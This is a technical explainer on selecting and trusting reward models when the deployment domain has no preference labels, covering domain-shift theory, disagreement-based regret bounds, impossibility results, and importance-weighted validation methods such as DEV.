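# Choosing and trusting a reward model when the deployment domain has no labels

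## Reward models and the problem of a domain without labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores where asking a person each time would be too slow or too expensive. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. This separates the problem of learning what the agent should achieve from the problem of learning how to achieve it. Today the agent is usually a large language model, and the feedback is usually a comparison between two answers.

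Collecting comparisons requires people who can judge the answers, and they are easier to find for some languages and subjects than others. Developers therefore often train a reward model on comparisons from one domain and use it in another, where nobody has marked which answers are better. They usually have several reward models to choose from and no direct way to check which works.

### How preference pairs become scores

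The unit of training data is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The reward model r gives each response a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that y⁺ is the preferred one:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

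Training adjusts the parameters θ of the reward model to minimize the average negative logarithm of this probability over N labelled pairs:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

If the preferred response scores 2 points above the other, the model assigns it a probability of 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13, so large mistakes dominate the loss.

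The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on differences between scores, and so does the Bradley–Terry loss, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Adding 5 to the score of every Korean response would therefore change neither. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same content in 23 languages and found that scores were higher in languages with less text on the web. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of responses above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though pairwise accuracy often exceeded 90%.

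Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, a language model generates N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both uses require a reward model that ranks responses well, although the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy does not always train the best policy.

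In 2026 reward models come in several forms. A scalar reward model puts a small output layer on a language model and returns one number. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this form discriminative in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. A generative judge writes an assessment, and the developer extracts a verdict or score from the text. Some developers train these judges, while others use a general language model as an LLM judge by prompting it to say which of two responses is better. A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score of response y on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. A judge still has to apply the rubric, and mid-sized language models often do it badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric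 Rewards* (2026) describes training the judge first to match the median credit that several frontier models gave on each criterion.

### Two kinds of shift

The source domain is where preference labels exist and the developer trains the reward model. The target domain is the deployment domain, where the developer may have prompts and responses but has no preference labels.

Under covariate shift, the prompts and responses change between the domains but the rule that decides which response is better does not. Suppose a reward model learned to compare English summaries and must now compare German translations of them. The text is new to it, but the summary that was more faithful to the article in English is still more faithful in German. Covariate shift can also arise without a change of deployment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning moves the policy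 towards responses unlike those that annotators compared, so the reward model must score text for which its training data hardly constrain its scores.

Under preference shift, the rule that determines which response is better changes. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, and one response says 30 days while the other says 60. The better response depends on the country, so moving the service abroad can reverse the label even though both responses stay the same. A change in the people whose preferences count can have the same effect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists cultural context, expertise and long interaction with a system among the causes, and notes that a fixed reward model recovers only if it is trained on new preference data.

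The amount of preference shift between jurisdictions depends partly on what the prompt contains. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer legal answers supported by a supplied passage, and to prefer a refusal when the passage is insufficient. Their training data came mainly from the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, yet accuracy on a benchmark of US housing statutes rose by 16.2 percentage points. The rule "prefer what the passage supports" holds in both countries, so when the prompt includes the applicable statute, part of what looked like preference shift becomes covariate shift.

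Methods for handling a new domain fall into two families based on the data they use. Domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Some adapted reward models learn internal features that are similar in both domains. Domain generalization trains on several labelled source domains and aims to do well on an unseen one without using any target data. A developer who has unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain can use either approach. A developer who must ship before seeing any target text can use only domain generalization or plain training (empirical risk minimization, ERM), which minimizes average error on the pooled source data and adds no term for new domains.

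### How much accuracy a new domain costs

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reported an early measurement in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an openly available reward model, small by present standards, on pairs of English summaries similar to its training data. They then tested it again with the prompts, the responses or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German, keeping the original labels and averaging the results over the three languages.

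| Prompts | Responses | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by about two points, and translating the responses lowered it by more than six. Translating both cut the model's lead over guessing from 22.3 points to 14.4. Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, which suggests that the model judged the responses largely without regard to the prompts. That would be a serious weakness in judging legal advice, where a polished answer to the wrong question is worthless.

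The last column concerns the reward model's confidence in a comparison, which is the Bradley–Terry probability of whichever response it scores higher. A well-calibrated model gets, for example, 80% of the comparisons right when it is 80% confident. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of comparisons grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size. Translating the prompts reduced this error, while translating the responses raised it. To examine this pattern in more detail, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words at increasing rates. Light damage to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Heavy damage left the text close to gibberish, and confidence collapsed too, making calibration better than on clean English. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words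 damaged, which is within the overconfident range. Text in a real new domain will mostly be like this, unfamiliar but readable, so a reward model's confidence there is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The experiment covers one model and one task, and translation errors may account for some of the loss. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) later found that reward models do better when the translation is better. On its benchmark, an English test set translated into 23 languages, scalar reward models scored on average more than 8% lower than in English, and generative judges about 3% lower. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer models have since beaten those scores.

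Larger and more recent reward models still lose accuracy when the preference data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one human- or AI-labelled preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.34% on that dataset and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, another collection of helpfulness comparisons. The same base model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.64% on it. The 11.66-point gap between the two models on Anthropic Helpful is more informative than the first model's drop between datasets, because it allows for Anthropic Helpful being harder.

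This gap averaged 5.22 points over all 24 combinations of source, target and base model, but it varied widely. The accuracies that Le and colleagues list give a mean gap of about 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. In four combinations, all with the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the reward model trained on another dataset beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gap cannot be attributed to one kind of shift, because prompts, responses and the preference rule all changed together. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the two projects also labelled their data differently.

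Reward models show a similar weakness in law, though its size is less certain. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,331 Chinese legal preference pairs. Scalar reward models scored between about 63% and 78%, while the best general-purpose LLM judge reached 86.85%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law. But in their own check, human annotators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, so the better scalar models may be closer to the practical ceiling than they appear.

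### Twenty candidates and no Korean labels

Suppose a team has trained 20 reward models on English preference pairs about legal advice and will deploy one of them in Korean. It has thousands of Korean response pairs with their prompts, but no lawyer has marked the better response in any of them. If the Korean users ask about the same law as the English users did, the team faces something close to covariate shift. If they ask about Korean law, it faces preference shift as well.

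The 20 candidate reward models differ in method, hyperparameters, checkpoint and seed, so choosing a model means choosing all four. The method is either plain training or some form of adaptation. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the team fixes before training. The checkpoint is the point in training at which the team saved the model. The seed is the number that starts the random processes of training, such as the ordering of examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed still produce different models.

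Ordinarily a team would set aside some labelled pairs from the deployment domain, compute each candidate's pairwise accuracy on them, and keep the most accurate one. It cannot do this with the Korean pairs because they have no labels, and both pairwise accuracy and the Bradley–Terry loss require knowing which response is y⁺. The held-out English pairs do have labels, but they only measure performance in English.

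Evidence on Korean itself points both ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that reward models trained only on English data were about as effective in Korean; one of them scored 88.14% on a Korean test set and 92.5% on an English one. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference does not isolate the effect of language. Zhou and colleagues used parallel content, and all four of their scalar reward models did worse in Korean. Pairwise accuracies, in percent:

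| Reward model | Chat, English | Chat, Korean | Safety, English | Safety, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98 | 97 | 92 | 85 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 81 | 93 | 83 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99 | 92 | 93 | 80 |

The losses range from 1 to 13 points, and the models' ranking changes. On safety, the model with the lowest English accuracy ties for the highest in Korean. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The first two models in the table are one point apart on English chat but score 97% and 56% in Hebrew.

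The team can run all 20 candidates on the Korean pairs and examine the scores, the gaps between them, and how often two candidates disagree. A validator is a score computed without target labels and used to rank candidates. It can use these outputs, the labelled English data, or both, and the team deploys the candidate it ranks first. Oracle selection picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. This is impossible in a real deployment without labels, but it shows the best result that any choice among the 20 could give.

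The distance between the two is the selection regret. If A(k) is the target accuracy of candidate k and k̂ is the candidate chosen, then

selection regret = maxₖ A(k) − A(k̂)

Suppose a Korean chat service had to choose among the four models in the table, using English chat accuracy as the validator. It would choose Skywork-LLaMA, which scores 92% in Korean. Oracle selection would choose BTRM-Qwen, which scores 97%, so the regret is 5 points. A regret of zero means only that no other candidate was better. If all the candidates are poor in Korean, even a perfect validator will select a poor reward model. Computing the regret requires target labels, so researchers study validators on domains that have labels and hide those labels until the choice is made. Most of the large experiments of this kind have used image classifiers, and how far their results apply to reward models is a separate question.

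## What unlabelled data can and cannot tell you

The team with 20 reward models and no Korean labels can run any two of them on its Korean pairs and measure d, the share of pairs on which they pick different responses. Choosing the worse of the two models lowers accuracy on the Korean pairs by at most d. The value of d also determines a risk that no method of choosing without labels can remove. Both results follow from simple counting and apply directly to reward models. The later theorems are about classifiers with two possible labels. These include models that pick the better of two responses, but the experiments cited with the theorems mostly use images.

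### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose candidates 1 and 2 disagree on a share d of the Korean pairs. Korean annotators would side with candidate 1 on every disputed pair in World 1, and with candidate 2 on every disputed pair in World 2. The annotators' verdicts on all other pairs are the same in both worlds. The prompts, responses, candidates' scores and labelled English data are also the same, because none of them depends on the uncollected verdicts.

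A validator that follows a fixed rule, however elaborate, must return the same candidate in both worlds because it works from the same data. Its regret is d in World 2 if it returns candidate 1, and d in World 1 if it returns candidate 2. A randomized rule that picks candidate 1 with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)d in World 1 and pd in World 2. These add up to d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of d/2 in both worlds, and no label-free rule has a better worst case.

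The two worlds need not be equally likely. A team with good reason to expect World 1 can choose much more accurately than a coin flip would, but that reason has to come from knowledge of how English and Korean preferences are related. It is also plausible for one model to be right in most disputes. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compared reward models on the samples where they disagreed most. The top-ranked model matched the reference verdict on 91.6% of its contested samples, and the bottom-ranked one on 36.7%.

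### What disagreement puts at stake

When the two candidates pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair adds equally to their accuracies. When they pick different responses, exactly one is right. If candidate 1 is right on a share q of the disputed pairs, then

A(1) − A(2) = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the two accuracies can differ by at most d. How much they actually differ depends on how the annotators would split the disputed pairs:

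| Disputed pairs won by the better candidate | Accuracy gap if d = 3% | Accuracy gap if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 1.5 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 3 points | 20 points |

If d is 3%, the candidates disagree on 30 of 1,000 Korean pairs, and the worse one is at most 3 points behind, so the team could reasonably pick the cheaper model. If d is 20%, they disagree on 200 pairs, and the worse one could be 20 points behind. That is more than twice the drop LeVine and colleagues found in their reward model when they translated both prompts and responses. The team can measure d quite precisely. With 5,000 randomly drawn pairs, the margin of error on a d of 20% is about 1.1 points.

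Similar accuracy in English is no reason to expect a small d in Korean. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. Agreement was substantially lower between models pretrained from different seeds. This is called underspecification, which means that the source data do not determine how a model behaves elsewhere.

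The team can compute the 190 pairwise disagreement rates among the 20 candidates. The regret of choosing candidate k, meaning the accuracy lost by not choosing the best candidate, is at most k's largest disagreement rate with any other candidate. Without further assumptions, the true labels could always make the regret that large. If no two candidates disagree on more than 3% of response pairs, the best candidate is at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

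The same counting shows that labelling a pair cannot change the candidates' order by accuracy if they all pick the same response. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers 108 times across nine datasets. Labels on the disputed examples alone settled every choice by accuracy, but none when the measure also considered which predictions each classifier was most confident about. If the Korean service will send its least confident comparisons to a lawyer, labels on the pairs where all candidates agree matter too.

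Disagreement reveals much less about how good the candidates are. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who always agree could have any accuracy. If d is 20%, the two accuracies add up to at most 180%, so at least one candidate is wrong on at least 10% of pairs. If d is zero, both could be 95% accurate or both 40%.

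### A bound with a term nobody can measure

A well-known theorem relates error in the target domain to quantities that seem easier to obtain. Write ε_S(h) for the share of source pairs on which model h picks the worse response, and ε_T(h) for the same share in the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every model h in a class H satisfies

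ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + λ

The class H might be every reward model that fine-tuning a particular base model could produce. Half the divergence, ½ D(S, T), is the largest change between domains in how often any two models in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single model in H can achieve. (When the divergence comes from finite samples, the bound includes a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

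The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ:

1. If h is wrong on a target pair, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate in the target domain.
2. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source domain by at most ½ D(S, T).
3. Two models that disagree on a source pair cannot both be right, so their source disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
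4. Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

The team can estimate source error from its English labels. In principle, it can also estimate the divergence from unlabelled text, since counting disagreements requires no labels. But it can't estimate λ without target labels, which it needs both to find h* and to measure the target error of h*.

Suppose tenants in two countries ask the same questions and receive the same responses, so the divergence is zero. If differences in their laws reverse which response is better on 20% of pairs, every model is wrong about those pairs in one country or the other, so λ is at least 20%. A reward model with 5% error in one country could have 25% error in the other. If the two countries had the same law, λ might be close to zero, but the unlabelled text would be the same.

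The Korean text also doesn't affect how the bound ranks the 20 candidates if they all belong to one class H. The divergence and λ are properties of the class, so they are the same for every candidate, and ranking by the bound gives the same order as ranking by source error.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, write that bounds of this type are also often intractable to compute and usually too loose to be informative. They replace λ with a separate assumption about each model. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the candidate on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The bound on target error is the candidate's source error plus the critic's extra disagreement on target data, with an allowance for sampling. It holds if the true labels do not differ from the candidate's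 predictions by more than the critic's predictions do. On image benchmarks it held almost always, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

This bound differs between candidates, so a team could use it to rank them. But as Rosenfeld and Garg note, their assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so proving that it holds for a particular shift requires target labels. Their critic is also a simple function of features learned from source data, so it may suit a change in image style better than a change in the law, which might not show up in those features.

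Another way to remove λ is to assume that the rule for preferring responses never changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) makes this assumption in its bound for adapted reward models.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better algorithm could do without some of these conditions. It considers any algorithm that receives a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample, each of any finite size. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, as the earlier bound implies. If only one of them holds, adding covariate shift is not enough. Under mild conditions on the class of models, every algorithm then faces some target labelling for which, with probability at least one half, its error is at least one half.

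Their simplest example places points at equal small steps along a line. The source domain contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target domain contains the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The available models are thresholds, which label everything to the left of some position 1 and everything else 0. The divergence is tiny because the points interleave. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains, so the two sets of labels never conflict. Yet the threshold that fits the source best is wrong on nearly every target point. The proof then adds a second possible target where the even-numbered points are all labelled 0. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases and its two errors add up to 1, so it must do badly in at least one of them. This is the two-worlds argument applied to training a model instead of choosing one.

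The example matters for the Korean team because an English pair and a Korean pair never contain the same text, so covariate shift, taken literally, places no restriction on what Korean annotators prefer. The team needs the stronger assumption that a response keeps its label when translated, so that preferences depend on meaning and not on language. This is plausible for a faithful summary but doubtful for advice about notice periods.

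More data would not solve the problem either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the developer knows the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution completely, and it puts no restriction on the classifier. It shows that the classifier's target accuracy can then be determined if and only if the available information and assumptions leave just one possible rule for labelling target inputs. If two rules remain possible, a classifier could give, wherever they differ, an answer that is more probable under the second rule than under the first. Its error would be higher under the first rule, and the data cannot show which rule is true.

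No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping classes whose proportions change in the target data, while each class looks the same as before. The same unlabelled data could also come from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. The two explanations imply different errors for the same classifier, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. Without target labels or restrictions on the shift, no method can guarantee how often the set contains the right label for each class.

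Choosing a model requires less information than estimating its accuracy. The team only needs to know whether q is above or below one half for the candidates it is comparing, not the full rule behind Korean preferences. Garg and colleagues' theorem therefore does not by itself rule out choosing a model without labels, but the two-worlds argument does, unless the team makes an assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

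### Aligned features can reverse the answer

Many domain adaptation methods are designed to shrink the bound by learning features with the same distribution in both domains while keeping source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which the feature distributions match exactly and source error is zero, but the model still fails on the target domain.

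Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 otherwise. A model that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero. Now let the feature map add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no test could tell them apart. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval for source data and to the lower half for target data. Any model that uses these features is wrong in exactly one domain at every point, so

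ε_S + ε_T = 1

A source error of 2% therefore means a target error of 98%. The feature map itself raised λ from 0 to 1.

Suppose annotators in both languages prefer detailed answers, but adapting the reward model has matched the features of brief Korean answers to those of detailed English ones. The model would have excellent accuracy in English and the feature distributions would coincide, but it would score brief Korean answers above detailed ones. A validator that favours low source error and close alignment would rank this candidate first.

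Zhao and colleagues also proved that aligned features force a large combined error when the proportions of the labels differ between domains. That theorem can't be used to predict failure on preference pairs shown in random order, because the first response is better half the time in every domain. A model can still fail in this case, as it does in the counterexample, where the labels are also evenly split.

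In their experiments on handwritten and street-number digits, the label proportions differed between source and target. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Choosing the checkpoint with the best source accuracy would therefore have selected a late one, with lower target accuracy than an earlier checkpoint.

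### Assumptions that would make selection possible

Every validator relies on an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds, whether or not its designer states it. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that using a method because it worked in past experiments means assuming that the conditions behind its success will hold for the next shift. Three such assumptions underlie most methods in use.

Covariate shift with overlap is one case in which target accuracy can be determined. Overlap means that every kind of pair in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. Garg and colleagues show that importance weighting then gives the target accuracy, by counting source examples more heavily if they are common in the target domain.

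If different models make independent errors, their agreement is evidence that they are right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a result of this kind for choosing among weak supervisors, models whose imperfect labels train another model. With at least three supervisors whose errors are unrelated in a suitable sense, unlabelled data provide everything needed to settle every choice except one number.

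The last is a stable link between source and target accuracy, meaning that candidates that do better in English also do better in Korean. The English labels would then be enough to rank them, but Zhou and colleagues' safety results in English and Korean show that this link can fail.

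## Choosing by accuracy on labelled source data

The team with 20 candidates can use its labelled English pairs to measure each candidate's accuracy. It could pick the most accurate candidate, test which training settings carry over to unseen domains, or give more weight to English pairs that resemble the target pairs. Researchers developed these procedures mainly on image classifiers, but the calculations need only labelled examples and a loss, so they also apply to preference pairs.

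### A held-out source validation set

Before training, the team sets aside some labelled English pairs. Afterwards it computes each candidate k's accuracy on the n pairs it held out,

A_S(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ r_k(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r_k(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It deploys the candidate with the highest value. If the training data come from several domains, the team holds out part of each and pools the parts.

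Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, note that this procedure assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. But a correct choice only requires that the most accurate candidate in English is also the most accurate in Korean, even if accuracy is much lower there.

The procedure needs no extra training and can score every checkpoint and seed, but its estimates are noisy. With 1,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 76%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points. The highest of 20 such estimates also tends to be too high, so the team needs fresh pairs to report the chosen model's English accuracy.

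### Leaving one domain out

With K labelled source domains, the team can rehearse the move to a new one:

1. Take one setting of the hyperparameters and train K reward models with it, each on all the source domains except one.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the domain left out of its training, and average the K results.
3. Repeat for every setting and keep the one with the highest average.
4. Train a final reward model with that setting on all K domains.

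The score of a setting h is (1/K) Σⱼ Aⱼ(r_{h,−j}), where r_{h,−j} is the reward model trained without domain j and Aⱼ is accuracy on that domain. Scoring 20 settings on five domains takes 100 training runs, plus one for the final model. The procedure selects a setting, so it cannot rank reward models the team has already trained, or choose a seed or checkpoint for the final model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that this method assumes the source and target domains are all drawn from one distribution over domains. Suppose the team's five domains are tenancy, employment, tax, immigration and family law, all in English. The score then measures transfer to a new legal subject, but the Korean service also involves a new language. Labelled pairs in German and Japanese would better test transfer to Korean. The sample is also only five domains, however many pairs each contains.

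Both procedures depend on assumptions about how the domains are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model and that, like fitting, it requires such assumptions. They therefore consider a training method for new domains incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Weighting source pairs to resemble the target

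Sometimes the team knows how the target differs from the source. Suppose the only difference that matters is answer length. Short answers make up 80% of the source pairs and 20% of the target pairs, and each candidate's accuracy at a given length is the same in both domains.

| Candidate | Short answers | Long answers | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
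| B | 74% | 70% | 73.2% | 70.8% |

A source validation set favours A, at a regret of 6.8 points. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each source pair by the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. Write z for a prompt with its two responses, and ℓ_k(z) for a loss that is 1 if candidate k picks the worse response and 0 otherwise. The estimated target error is

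R̂(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(zᵢ) ℓ_k(zᵢ), where w(z) = p_T(z) / p_S(z)

Averaging over the source multiplies each term by p_S(z), which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves the average over the target. Here short answers get a weight of 20/80 = 0.25 and long ones get 80/20 = 4. The weighted accuracies are 64.0% for A and 70.8% for B, so the team picks B. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) credits Sugiyama and colleagues (2007) with using these weights for validation.

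The weighted estimate depends mostly on the 200 long-answer pairs among 1,000 source pairs. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The 1,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 308 unweighted ones, and the margin of error on A's accuracy roughly doubles to 5.4 points. If long answers were rarer in the source, the choice might depend on a few pairs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an extreme case with classifiers, where most datasets had only two validation examples for each rare group and the validation score weighted every group equally. The score overestimated test performance, and using it sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters. A long search can find a model that gets both examples right by chance.

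### Deep embedded validation

Real preference pairs differ in more than length, so the team has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell source pairs from target pairs. With n_S source pairs and n_T target pairs,

w(z) = (n_S / n_T) × P(target | z) / P(source | z)

If the samples are equally large and the classifier gives a pair an 80% chance of coming from the target, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

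Deep embedded validation (DEV), by You et al., trains this classifier on the candidate's internal features, which in a reward model could be the activations just before the output layer. Adaptation usually makes these features more alike across domains than the raw inputs are, so the weights vary less.

DEV also adjusts for unlucky samples. The true weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution, so a sample mean above or below 1 indicates that the sample is unbalanced. This makes the weights a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that helps to correct the estimate of another. With W for the weights and L for the weighted losses,

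R_DEV = mean(L) + η (mean(W) − 1), where η = −Cov(L, W) / Var(W)

If the 1,000 source pairs happen to include 180 long answers instead of 200, the mean weight is 0.925 and candidate A's weighted error is 32.9% instead of 36%. The coefficient η is −0.413, so the correction adds 0.413 × 0.075, or 3.1 points, which brings the error estimate back to 36%. The correction is exact here because there are only two kinds of pair and A's accuracy on each matches the table. In general, it only reduces the variance.

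You and colleagues tested DEV by choosing learning rates and other settings for adapted image classifiers. Average target accuracy of the selected models, in percent:

| Selection by | VisDA (synthetic to real images) | Office-31 (three image sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.36 | 82.58 |
| Importance weighting on pretrained features | 54.72 | 83.69 |
| DEV | 72.42 | 87.75 |
| Target labels (oracle) | 72.55 | 88.16 |

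On VisDA, weighting with unadapted features did worse than no weighting, which You and colleagues attribute to unstable weights. DEV without the control variate reached 70.22% there, so most of the gain over plain source error came from using adapted features. These results come from DEV's own designers, who used one adaptation method per dataset.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found a practical defect. DEV scores have no upper limit, and they can become enormous when the weights vary little, because η divides by their variance. (Their formula for η also lacks the minus sign, and without it the correction would push the estimate the wrong way.) Their normalized variant, DEVN, divides the weights by the largest one and then shifts them so that they average 1:

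w′ᵢ = 1 + (wᵢ − mean(W)) / max(W)

Since the new weights always average 1, the control-variate term disappears and the scores cannot grow without limit. But DEVN makes only a fraction 1/max(W) of importance weighting's adjustment. In the example, the largest original weight is 4. Full weighting lowers A's accuracy by 12 points and B's by 2.4, while DEVN lowers them by 3 and 0.6. DEVN scores A at 73.0% and B at 72.6%, so it picks the wrong candidate. As the largest original weight grows, DEVN approaches plain source accuracy. That may be why Musgrave and colleagues found it better than DEV on the two datasets where plain source accuracy already ranked models well.

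### Where weighting fails

All these weights require the source and target data to overlap. English and Korean text don't, so reweighting English pairs can't make them represent Korean ones. A classifier can tell the two languages apart by their alphabets, so it gives every English pair almost no chance of being Korean and a weight near zero.

The team could compute the weights from properties that both languages share, such as subject and length, or translate the Korean pairs into English first. Either step restores some overlap but depends on the assumption that language itself does not affect which candidate is right. Zhou and colleagues' multilingual results give reason to doubt that assumption, since their reward models' accuracy changed with the language even when the content was the same.

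You et al. argue that the source and target domains can overlap well in the adapted features even when they don't in the raw inputs. But the features must also preserve the rule that decides which response is better. In Zhao et al.'s counterexample, every weight would be 1 and the weighted error would be zero, even though the model is wrong on every target example.

Weighting also cannot detect preference shift, because the weights depend only on the text. If target annotators reverse the label on a random half of the long-answer pairs, candidates A and B both score 50% on long answers, and their overall accuracies are 56.0% and 54.8%. The weighted estimates are still 64.0% and 70.8%, so the team picks B, now the worse candidate, and overestimates its accuracy by 16 points.

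### When only some source pairs have labels

Source labels can mislead for another reason. If lawyers label only the pairs that interest them, the labelled pairs may not represent even the English data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem of selective labels together with covariate shift. They evaluate one fixed model, which can be any black box. Let D be 1 for a source pair that someone labelled and 0 otherwise, and let π(z) be the probability that a source pair like z gets a label. The target error is then

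R(k) = E_S[ w(z) × (D / π(z)) × ℓ_k(z) ]

If the lawyers labelled every short-answer pair but only half of the long ones, each labelled long pair in the example would count 4 × 2 = 8 times. The formula requires four conditions:

- Whether a pair gets a label depends only on recorded features, not on anything else related to the answer.
- The rule that determines the label is the same in both domains.
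- Every kind of source pair has some chance of being labelled.
- The ratio of target to source frequency has an upper limit.

Multiplying two sets of estimated weights gives unstable results, so Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a second model that predicts the candidate's loss from the features. They average the predicted loss over the unlabelled target data, then correct this average using the weighted prediction errors on the labelled source data. Errors in the weights and in the loss model affect the estimate mainly through their product, so it can be good even if both are somewhat inaccurate.

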